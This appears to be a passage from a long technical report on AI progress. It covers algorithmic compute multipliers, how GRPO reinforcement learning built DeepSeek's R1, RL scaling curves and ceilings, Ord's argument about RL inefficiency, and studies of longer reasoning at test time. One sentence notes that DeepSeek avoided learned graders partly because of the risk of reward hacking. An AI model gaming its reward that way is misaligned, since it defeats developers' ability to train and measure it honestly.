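| Epoch AI | Best guess including post-training | 10 | 2–50 | 12 |
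| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 | 7–10 |

The sources measure different things, so their average would mean little. Even estimates that agree may not be comparable. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026) lists three that all imply a halving every six to eight months, but questions what they measure. One concerns text prediction, one is Amodei's guess, and one is based on the falling prices of open models. The low figures in the table come from small experiments with public techniques, and the high ones from commercial models whose developers had better data, private methods and stronger models to learn from. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute might need between half a year and several years to reach the leader's old level. Most of the estimates for commercial models imply less than two years.

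In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Arden Berg estimate that GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary chat model, would have needed around ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA and two sets of mathematics problems. They attribute about half of the benefit of reasoning training to the RL itself and the rest to longer reasoning when the model is used.

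If the factor of ten applied to V3, DeepSeek would have needed about 24 million more GPU-hours of pretraining to achieve what 147,000 GPU-hours of work on R1 did. This comparison applies a result from OpenAI's models to DeepSeek's, and it covers only subjects with answers that a program can check. It also ignores the compute needed to generate long answers. Even so, it shows how much more RL improved models per GPU-hour than pretraining did at what Amodei calls the "crossover point", when companies had only begun to spend money on RL.

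### When compute and technique multiply

Suppose a laboratory increases its compute a hundredfold and adopts techniques with a constant multiplier of 10, so its effective compute grows a thousandfold. Without the techniques, its effective compute would have been 90% lower, and without the additional compute, 99% lower. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of a whole. In this case, taking logarithms solves the problem by turning the product into a sum, to which techniques contribute one third and compute two thirds.

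If a technique's compute multiplier grows with scale, its share of the credit for progress depends on whether the laboratory adopts the technique or buys more chips first. For example, if a technique multiplies effective compute by 4 at the laboratory's old budget and by 40 at a budget 100 times larger, the total gain is 4,000 in either order. If the laboratory adopts the technique first, the technique contributes a factor of 4, or 17% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If it buys the chips first, the technique contributes a factor of 40, or 44%. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues handle this kind of problem with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages over the possible orders. It gives a consistent answer, here about 31%, but the averaging is a convention for dividing credit, and nothing in the laboratory's records would correspond to it.

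The measured rate of progress also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, with nothing new invented after the first year. Compared with LSTMs, the efficiency of these models appears to improve by 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Compared with ordinary transformers, their advantage stays at twofold. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) shows that the choice of performance target matters too. Old methods can reach an easy target with enough compute, which makes technique seem unimportant, but almost no amount of compute gets them to a hard one. The choice of target alone can change estimates of the pace of progress by a factor of about ten.

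Some techniques have no meaningful multiplier at small scale. Patel and Han argue that the main achievement of research on model design was to make more compute usable. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out, and chips sit idle waiting for data. A method that prevents these problems may save no compute in a small run that would have worked anyway, but a large run may fail without it. DeepSeek's technique of letting V3's chips exchange data while they calculate is an example, since it would have been of little use on a single chip.

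A gain credited to better technique can also depend on the compute used to train an earlier model. The language model DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of its predecessor BERT with about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI, because it learned from BERT's output. The usual accounting leaves out BERT's training compute and therefore records a large gain in efficiency. V3's reported cost has the same gap, because V3 also learned partly from another model's output.

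## How reinforcement learning for reasoning works and what more compute adds

The RL that turned V3 into R1-Zero took only a small fraction of the chip time that DeepSeek used for pretraining. Whether a company with many more chips can get much more out of the same method depends on what the chips do during RL and on the point at which more compute stops improving the model.

### Scoring answers against each other

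The verifier's score alone is not enough to determine how strongly an RL algorithm should reinforce an answer, because a correct answer to a question that the model always gets right is no reason to change the model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older and widely used algorithm, trains a second network to predict the score and reinforces answers that score above the prediction. DeepSeek used its own algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes less compute because it needs no second network. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each score with the group's average.

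If the answers in a group have scores *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the advantage of answer *i* is

*z_i* = (*r_i* − mean of the scores) / (standard deviation of the scores).

Suppose the model writes four answers to a question, two of them correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean and standard deviation of the scores are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The update makes every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, including those in any good steps. If only one of the four is correct, its advantage is +1.73 and the others have −0.58, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the answers contribute nothing to the update.

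GRPO also limits how much the model changes in response to one answer. Let *ρ* be the probability that the model now gives to a piece of text, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote that text. The algorithm adjusts the model to maximise the average of

min(*ρ* · *z*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) · *z*),

where the clip function moves any *ρ* outside the interval to the nearest end of it. Take *ε* = 0.2 and a piece of correct text with a probability of 0.10. Raising the probability to 0.12 increases the objective, but raising it further does not. For wrong text, the incentive stops once the probability has fallen to 0.08. A small penalty for drifting away from a recent copy of the model completes the formula.

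The limit is necessary because the model keeps changing while it trains on answers it has already written. In DeepSeek's training runs, the model wrote 8,192 answers at a time, and the software divided them into 16 batches and made one update with each. By the last batch, the model had been updated 15 times since writing the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* gives an *ε* of 10 for R1's first round of RL, which allows *ρ* to rise to 11 and sets no effective lower limit. DeepSeek warns that a tight limit discards the learning signal from many tokens, while a loose one can make training unstable.

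### Where the chips go

R1-Zero wrote its 5.3 million answers in steps of 32 questions, with 16 answers per question. Each answer took an average of 68 seconds of chip time, or a little under four cents at $2 an hour. Most of that time probably went into writing the answers, even though writing accounts for only about a quarter of the arithmetic. By the usual rule, a model needs about two operations per active parameter to write a token and about six to learn from it. But a model has to write its answer one token at a time, and the chip spends much of that time fetching data from memory. During the update, it can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 64 chips to write answers and 16 to update the model in its standard experiments.

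Scoring the answers can also take a lot of compute. The learned grader that DeepSeek used for helpfulness had the same architecture as R1. DeepSeek kept such graders out of the reasoning training partly because of the risk of reward hacking and partly because retraining them takes compute.

This division of work affects which chips are useful. Amodei considers DeepSeek's H20 chips less efficient for training but more efficient for sampling. Since RL consists mostly of sampling, H20s may be more useful for building reasoning models than their weakness in pretraining suggests.

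### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict the result of a long RL run from a short one, as developers already do for pretraining. They worked mostly at Meta and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. In most of the experiments they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps they tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. After *C* GPU-hours, the share of correct answers *R* was close to

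*R* = *R₀* + (*A* − *R₀*) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*).

*R₀* is the starting score, and *A* is the ceiling the score approaches as compute grows. When *C* equals *C*_mid, the fraction is one half, so the model has made half of its eventual gain. The exponent *B* determines how steeply the score rises. The score follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

The largest test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as R1-Zero took, though with a smaller model on faster chips. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding the unsteady start, and it predicted a ceiling of 0.645. The second half of the run followed the prediction closely. If they had fitted a power law, the usual formula for pretraining, to the same data, it would have predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

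On the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000 hours, so doubling the compute added less than 5% of the gain. However, the formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so extra compute in this study meant repeating the same problems many times. R1-Zero went through its questions only 1.6 times. A company that can supply new problems may be able to keep improving its models for longer.

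### Techniques that raise the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings they found, most of them from earlier work, into a recipe called ScaleRL. They concluded that many popular refinements, such as different ways of averaging the loss or normalising the advantages, mainly change how quickly a model approaches its performance ceiling. Some other choices change the ceiling itself.

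| Version of ScaleRL | GPU-hours to half the gain (*C*_mid) | *B* | Ceiling (*A*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8-billion-parameter model | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

All three changes to the standard version take more compute to reach the halfway point, and all three end higher. At 5,000 GPU-hours, the standard version has made 79% of its gain and the version with longer answers only 18%, so stopping there would make longer answers look like a mistake. However, longer answers add only 3.5 percentage points, and repeated runs gave ceilings that differed by up to about 2 points. The larger model, Scout, made a much clearer difference. This mixture-of-experts model, which Meta had pretrained, passed the small model's best score with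 a sixth of the RL compute. Compute spent on pretraining therefore raises what RL can achieve afterwards.

One technique in the study, using 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer, takes very little compute. It reduces a mismatch between the software that writes answers and the software that updates the model, which calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. This mismatch makes the ratio *ρ* in the GRPO formula differ from one even if the model has not changed, and the error affects training. In a test on an early version of the recipe, the fix raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

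The fix does not add nine points in every case. When Khatri and colleagues removed it from the finished recipe, the small model did about as well as before, although Scout did worse. Similarly, a newer loss function raised the ceiling considerably in early tests, but the old one reached a similar ceiling once the other improvements were in place. In these later tests, removing any single component changed the ceiling by no more than the margin of error. The benefits of these techniques overlap, much like those of the architectural improvements in the previous section.

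The early ceilings are also less certain than the later ones. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours and the version with the precision fix after about 6,000, so no run came near the compute needed to observe a ceiling directly. The study's version of DeepSeek's recipe also broke down after 6,000 GPU-hours, but it used an *ε* of 0.2, whereas DeepSeek used 10. Khatri and colleagues found that the upper clipping limit changes the ceiling of a closely related algorithm, so their curve for the recipe may differ considerably from the one DeepSeek obtained.

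### When compute cannot replace technique

An invented example shows how a recipe's ceiling affects the value of chips. Recipes X and Y both start at *R₀* = 0.20 with *B* = 1. X has a ceiling of 0.52 and reaches half its gain at 2,000 GPU-hours, while Y has a ceiling of 0.61 but needs 4,000 GPU-hours to reach half its gain.

| GPU-hours | Score with X | Score with Y |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.360 | 0.337 |
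| 4,000 | 0.413 | 0.405 |
| 8,000 | 0.456 | 0.473 |
| 16,000 | 0.484 | 0.528 |
| 100,000 | 0.514 | 0.594 |

X scores higher at 2,000 hours, but Y overtakes it at about 5,100 hours. At 16,000 hours Y scores 0.528, which is above X's ceiling, so X could not reach that score with any amount of compute.

The compute multiplier of Y over X therefore changes with scale. X needs 1,500 hours to match what Y achieves in 2,000, a multiplier of 0.75, so Y is the worse technique for small amounts of compute. To match Y at 8,000 hours, X needs 11,700, a multiplier of 1.5. To match Y at 12,000 hours, it needs 49,200, a multiplier of 4.1. From about 14,200 hours on, X cannot match Y with any amount of compute, so the multiplier is infinite. This is an extreme case of the growing multiplier that favours large laboratories, since a company limited to 2,000 hours would get better results from X.

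In the same example, about six times as much compute does not make up for the inferior recipe. A laboratory that trains with X for 100,000 GPU-hours reaches 0.514, which is lower than the result from training with Y for 16,000. But discovering that Y is better also takes compute, because Y looks worse at low compute. Khatri and colleagues used about four times as much compute on the whole study as on its largest run, and their later comparisons took 16,000 GPU-hours for each variant.

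### The crossover point

Amodei attributed R1's low price to RL for reasoning being at a "crossover point", where spending a little still brought large gains. He said a company must start from a strong pretrained model, a condition that summaries tend to omit.

DeepSeek's own figures support Amodei's point that spending on RL was small. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining, and its cost was near the lower end of the range Amodei gave as an illustration.

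In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gave a much higher figure for R1's RL, about 20% of V3's pretraining compute, based on an estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP and some 2 trillion generated tokens. Under DeepSeek's published settings, however, R1-Zero would have generated only 211 billion tokens even if all 5.3 million of its answers had run to the maximum length. At eight operations per active parameter per token, covering both generation and training, that comes to about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 2% of V3's training compute. R1's own RL took less than half as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's, so it can't account for the difference. RL's compute is a larger share of V3's when measured in GPU-hours than in FLOP because chips calculate less efficiently when they generate text.

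Epoch AI found even smaller shares for two other open models. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used 140,000 H100-hours of RL, less than 1% of the compute Meta had used to pretrain the original model, Llama 3.1 405B. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the share was less than 0.01%. Both had first been trained on the written reasoning of stronger models, Nemotron on R1's and Phi on that of OpenAI's o3-mini. Their shares are therefore low partly because other companies had already done RL on those stronger models.

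The largest developers quickly increased the compute they used for RL. OpenAI showed a chart indicating that o3, released in April 2025, used ten times as much training compute as o1, and Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the chart refers to RL alone. Khatri and colleagues report a similar jump between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Ord writes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* that a chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggests Grok 4 used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. If the chart is accurate, xAI had moved past the crossover point within six months of Amodei's essay.

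In the OpenAI chart, the score on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase in RL compute, or roughly 15 points for each tenfold increase. Progress was fairly even, so the early period was special because tenfold increases were cheap, not because they brought unusually large gains. Going from $100,000 to $1 million costs $900,000, while going from $100 million to $1 billion costs a thousand times as much for a gain that may be no larger. DeepSeek had already paid for V3, and it could afford the increases that mattered in January 2025.

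### When RL costs as much as pretraining

While RL is a small part of training, a company can increase it tenfold at little extra cost. If RL takes a share *s* of the compute used for pretraining, ten times as much RL multiplies total training compute by

(1 + 10*s*) / (1 + *s*).

| RL relative to pretraining | Increase in total compute from tenfold RL |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09x |
| 3.75% (R1-Zero) | 1.33x |
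| 10% | 1.8x |
| 100% (Grok 4, from xAI's chart) | 5.5x |
| 1,000% | 9.2x |

Epoch AI used this limit to predict a slowdown. In early 2025, RL compute seemed to be growing tenfold every three to five months, while the compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At tenfold every four months, RL would close a hundredfold gap in ten months and a thousandfold gap in fifteen. After that, RL compute could grow no faster than total training compute. Progress in reasoning might then slow as well, because part of its speed had come from this one-time catch-up.

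The argument is sound about compute but less certain about ability. Epoch AI says that most of the progress may have come from better data and algorithms, in which case models could keep improving quickly after compute growth slowed. It also lists reasons why RL might stall earlier. Suitable problems could run out, the skills might not carry over to subjects without clear answers, and finding good problems and graders might take so many experiments that the final run is a minor part of the cost.

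The slowdown would make the leaders easier for companies with few chips to keep up with, because the leaders could no longer scale up their RL training tenfold every few months. But each further step would cost the leaders hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and a company following them would eventually have to pay for about as much RL training or find a cheaper way to get the same result.

### How much an answer can teach

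Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that RL is a very inefficient way to learn because its training signal carries far less information per token than that of pretraining. In pretraining, the model receives the correct next token after every prediction, which is worth up to 16 bits at the beginning and about 3 bits once the model has become good at guessing. In RL with a right-or-wrong verifier, the model learns at most one bit from a complete answer, or 0.0001 bits per token if the answer is 10,000 tokens long. For an agent that works through a million tokens before it succeeds or fails, the maximum per token is a hundred times lower.

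One bit is the maximum, and it applies only when success and failure are equally likely. If the probability of success is *p*, the information in the result is

−*p* · log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) · log₂(1 − *p*).

At a success rate of 95%, this gives 0.29 bits, and at 99% only 0.08. GRPO has a similar weakness. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, all 16 answers in a group will be correct in 44% of cases, and the group then contributes nothing to training. ScaleRL reduces this waste by permanently dropping any problem that the model has solved at least 90% of the time. Developers therefore need a continuing supply of problems that are hard but not impossible for the current model.

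R1-Zero's 5.3 million RL answers contained at most 5.3 million bits of information about correctness, or about two thirds of a megabyte. At 3 bits per token, V3's pretraining text supplied some 44 trillion bits. Per GPU-hour, pretraining delivered around 300,000 times more information than RL.

Yet RL raised R1-Zero's AIME score about fivefold for a fraction of the cost of pretraining, so the quantity of information can't be what limits such gains. Ord anticipates this objection, pointing out that much of what a model learns from the internet is worthless to a user, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful. Partial credit could also supply more than one bit per answer, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few. Another explanation is that R1-Zero needed little new information because V3 already had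 much of the ability and RL only had to make it reliable.

The information gap also doesn't show that returns to RL must diminish faster than returns to pretraining. If RL needed a constant 10,000 times more compute for the same information, its curve would shift to the right on a logarithmic axis but keep its slope. The curve would flatten only if information per unit of compute fell during training, as it does when answers get longer. According to Ord, the first version of R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000.

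Ord expects RL to make models very good at the tasks developers choose and to help less with everything else. Pretraining, by contrast, improved models at thousands of things nobody had specifically trained them to do, from fashion advice to the politics of the Ming dynasty.

### How fast the returns diminish

In November 2025, Ord compared the returns from RL compute with those from the compute used to answer, using two charts of AIME scores from OpenAI's announcement of o1. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in answering compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore added about half as many points. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take four tenfold increases in RL compute, or 10,000 times as much.

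Ord finds the same pattern in later models. OpenAI's o3, trained with ten times as much RL compute as o1, matched o1's scores with about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 did the same relative to o3, but this is weak confirmation because Ord used the pattern itself to infer GPT-5's RL compute. He then combines his ratio with two earlier estimates, one of them from board games, of how compute used for training compares with compute used for answering. By this calculation, RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from the hundredfold increase in pretraining compute between successive GPT models.

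Ord estimates that by late 2025 companies had already increased the compute they used for RL about a millionfold while no more than doubling their total training costs. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by nearly a million. xAI, which trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, would need roughly a million data centres of that size. Ord expected tenfold or hundredfold increases to bring one or two more jumps, after which progress through RL would no longer be cheap.

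Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by making longer answers useful, but treats the factor of 10,000 as very uncertain because it comes from the slopes of a few points on charts that OpenAI published without absolute numbers. Better algorithms may also have made the curve steeper since o1. In the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL has more than twice the slope of GRPO, and OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while RL was a small part of the budget.

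The increase in compute needed to go from 20% to 80% depends heavily on the slope. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, it takes four tenfold increases, or a factor of 10,000. At 30 points, it takes two, or a factor of 100. So if better algorithms doubled the slope, they would remove the disadvantage Ord describes for RL. The comparison with ScaleRL can't establish that they did, because it involves a small model, a version of GRPO that DeepSeek did not use, and much less compute than o3.

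A steeper slope also doesn't help for long if the ceiling is near. With ScaleRL's standard settings, a tenfold increase in compute takes the model from 10% to 90% of its total gain, while OpenAI's curve kept rising over a ten-thousandfold increase. The most likely reason for the difference is that Khatri and colleagues deliberately kept the model and the problems fixed, whereas OpenAI could start from a stronger base model and add harder problems. If so, a company whose RL has levelled off should invest in pretraining and new problems before it buys more chips for the same run. Whether Ord is right to worry that developers are losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence would then depend on whether pretraining is still improving, because a better base model raises the ceiling for RL.

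### Newer evidence on scaling and transfer

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether the S-curve predicts better than a straight line against the logarithm of compute. In April, Meta had reported straight-line gains in training its model Muse Spark. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with GRPO for 200 steps and fitted both curves. They then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

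Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were almost identical. This is expected because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, so a short run is often not enough to tell whether a ceiling is near. After step 200, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. A second model, whose training set also included 5,000 programming problems, began to level off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions were good for mathematics and for the average of all tests, but unreliable for programming and planning.

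The same experiments bear on Ord's expectation about breadth. Cheng and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better and the other got worse, so gains in mathematics did not reliably predict results in other subjects. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help in every subject.

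To explain this, Cheng and colleagues compared how Qwen solved 240 problems before and after RL, with 16 answers to each. The average number of different strategies per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, the model used three strategies before RL, but afterwards all 16 answers used the same one, based on binary search. In their mathematical account, RL favours strategies that worked on similar training problems and keeps the base model's preferences among them. A new problem becomes easier if one of the favoured strategies solves it, and harder if RL has suppressed the strategies it needs.

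These are mid-sized models, and 350 steps is a short run, so the results may not hold for the largest systems. But they do fit R1's uneven gains in programming. R1 improved a lot in contests but only modestly in software engineering, where DeepSeek had done little RL. If skills transfer this unevenly, a company that wants a broadly capable model has to run RL on each kind of work separately. A large fleet of chips would be useful for this extra training, but only where someone has built the problems and a verifier that can grade the answers.

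## Letting a model reason for longer

Developers train a model with RL before releasing it, but the released model can still reason for longer on some questions than on others. A developer can cap the chain of thought, let users choose an effort setting, or let an agent work on a single task for millions of tokens. In each case the test-time compute is sequential, meaning that the model extends a single attempt and each new step can build on earlier ones. With parallel test-time compute, the model makes several separate attempts at the same question, and none can use what another has found.

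### What the extra tokens do

A language model does about the same amount of calculation for every token, whether the question is easy or hard. If it has to give the sum of 100 numbers immediately, all the adding must happen within the calculation for the first few tokens. With a chain of thought, it can write down a running total, read it back and add the next number, so each token requires only a small step. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, reports that the model also learned through RL to correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when the current one was failing.

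Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, tested this kind of correction in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by training it on R1's answers. They chose 90 points at which the small model already had the right answer to a mathematics problem. At each point, they inserted a sentence into its reasoning that falsely reported an error and gave a wrong answer. The model was right only 32% of the time when they made it answer immediately, but 94% of the time when they let it keep reasoning, about as often as without the false sentence.

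By the usual rule for writing tokens, the cost of an answer in FLOP is

2 × active parameters × tokens written.

R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so a direct reply of 300 tokens takes about 2.2 × 10¹³ FLOP. A reasoning chain of 12,000 tokens, the length Ord gives for R1 on an AIME problem, takes 8.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or 40 times as much. Generating about 3.7 billion answers of that length would take as much compute as training V3. These estimates are slightly too low for long answers because they leave out the work of attending to earlier text, which increases as the text grows.

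### How much accuracy longer reasoning adds

On OpenAI's chart, o1's AIME score rises roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of test-time compute. Ord read the rise as going from 20% to 80%, which is 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. If an answer takes one unit of compute at the 20% level, it takes 10 units at 50% and 100 at 80%.

o1's advantage over GPT-4o, which came from RL as well as from longer reasoning, varied by subject. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o solved 12% of the AIME problems and o1 74%. On the physics questions in GPQA, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 92.8%, but on the biology questions it rose only from 61.6% to 69.2%. A likely reason is that a model can derive many physics answers from general principles, while a biology question may turn on a fact that it either picked up in pretraining or did not.

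Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, have since measured the effect on newer models and harder tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, though not every model took every benchmark. Six of them took the five main benchmarks under identical conditions, and two more benchmarks came from earlier cybersecurity tests. On the main benchmarks, a model made ten attempts at each task, each with a limit of between 5 and 30 million tokens, including both the text it read and the text it wrote. When an attempt became too long for the model to process at once, a summary replaced the earlier parts. The model could keep working after submitting an answer and submit up to 999 times. In half of the attempts, it received feedback on whether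 each submission was correct.

The table compares the usual token limit for each benchmark with the limit in this study. The last column converts the average gain into points per tenfold increase in tokens, because the ranges differ widely.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
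| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small because its token limit was raised only slightly. All six models were still improving when they ran out of tokens, as were all ten models tested on a set of hacking exercises. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that models keep improving for longer on tasks that let them search, use tools and test their work. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it comes from 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

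These scores favor long attempts because a task counted as solved if any submission was correct, even when the model could not identify which one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was given feedback on whether its answer was correct and 8.3 points without that feedback. A user without a verifier should therefore expect less from a long attempt than the table shows.

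Some tasks need one long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt at each FrontierMath problem with ten shorter attempts that used the same total number of tokens, counting the problem as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Three of the newer models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, still solved more problems with the single long attempt.

### When longer reasoning stops helping

*Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that long answers were wrong more often than short ones among 960 answers to AIME 2024 problems by Nemotron-4B, a small model. It concludes that the additional computation was largely unproductive. The correlation does not establish this, because hard problems tend to produce both long answers and wrong ones.

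Accuracy among unfinished answers can fall even when no answer changes, because problems with right answers may finish first. Suppose a model has the right answer to three of four problems after 1,000 tokens. If it then finishes two of those three, one right and one wrong answer remain, and accuracy among unfinished answers falls from 75% to 50%. Zhou and colleagues separated this selection effect from real changes by following the same chains of thought over time. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by about 8 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The loss of finished chains lowered it by 16.8 points, while improvement in the chains still running raised it by 8.5. Chains still running improved in all six models they tested.

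Models sometimes reach a correct answer and then lose it by continuing to reason. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which the small model had the right answer and let it continue four times from each. It finished with a wrong answer 3.6% of the time, mostly on a few problems. Stopping every chain at the best moment, which requires knowing the correct answers, would have raised accuracy by 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter version. It would also have saved 39% of the tokens, so overthinking on these problems mostly wastes compute. But none of the practical stopping rules they tried both saved tokens and improved accuracy.

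Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, give a much less favourable estimate. They cut the chains of thought of six models at many points and had each model answer 16 times from each point. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first reached its peak, and final accuracy was 9 points below that peak.

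The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. Zhou and colleagues' estimates of 1.8 and 2.5 points come from MATH, a set of competition problems, where Guan and colleagues also find a loss of 1.8 points. Guan and colleagues' average is high mainly because of GPQA, where the loss is 17 points, and a programming benchmark, where it is 12. Part of the loss is probably a statistical effect, since the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. GPQA is also a multiple-choice test, so a model that has not solved a problem may still favour the right option for a while by luck.

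Clearer evidence of harm comes from tasks with misleading details. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The answer was always two, but the questions also contained irrelevant probability statements or program code. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. When the researchers told it to reason for longer, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the probability statements and about 80% with the code. Its written reasoning often mentioned the simple answer and then returned to the distractions.

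Gema and colleagues also ran models without setting a reasoning length, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. When the questions included five distracting statements, R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. Accuracy did not fall this way when the instructions set the length, so R1 may have written more because its reasoning had already gone wrong. On logic puzzles, OpenAI's o3-mini did better at higher effort settings, but when the length was not set, its longer answers were worse. Only the experiments that controlled the length test whether more reasoning causes errors, and in those the harm depended on the model and the task. On ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

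The most useful reasoning length also depends on training. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites research by Wu and others in which accuracy rises and then falls with length, and the best length shrinks as models become more capable. McFadyen and colleagues tested models on six benchmarks. Newer models solved more tasks on all six, and on four they needed fewer tokens than older models for the tasks they could solve. Token use did not clearly change on the other two, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. RL can lengthen answers, as it did with R1-Zero, and better training can later shorten them, as when o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens.

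### Longer answers in place of more training

In August 2024, a month before o1, Snell, Lee and colleagues published *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*. They compared a small model that works longer on each question with a model that has about 14 times as many parameters and gives a single answer straight away. The small model was a version of Google's PaLM 2. They tested it on 500 problems from MATH, sorted into five levels of difficulty by how often it solved each one in 2,048 tries. To improve its answers, they either fine-tuned it to revise its own wrong answers one after another or had it search among partial solutions while a verifier scored each step.

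To make the comparison fair, they gave both sides the same total compute for training and use. A model with *M* times as many parameters takes *M* times as much compute for both. Per token, training takes about three times as much compute as use. If *R* is the number of tokens a model writes over its lifetime divided by the number it saw in pretraining, the small model can multiply its compute per question by

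*M* + 3(*M* − 1)/*R*.

| Tokens written relative to pretraining tokens (*R*) | Small model's compute per question, for *M* = 14 |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258x |
| 0.79 | 63x |
| 22 | 16x |

A model that generates little text over its lifetime can use a lot of compute on each question, because the developer saved so much compute on training. With a low *R*, the small model beat the larger one on easy and medium problems. On the hardest problems, extra test-time compute helped very little and the larger model did better. With *R* at 22, the small model kept its advantage only on the easier problems.

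The experiment gave the small model an important advantage, since the larger one got no additional test-time compute. Snell and colleagues also didn't count the compute needed to estimate each problem's difficulty, which they used to choose a strategy. However, their model revised its answers poorly by later standards. It turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision, because it was trained only on examples in which the earlier answers were wrong. They had to use a majority vote or a verifier to pick an answer from the whole sequence of revisions. RL for reasoning has since made long attempts more reliable, so test-time compute may now compare better with a larger model on harder problems than it did in their 2024 experiment.

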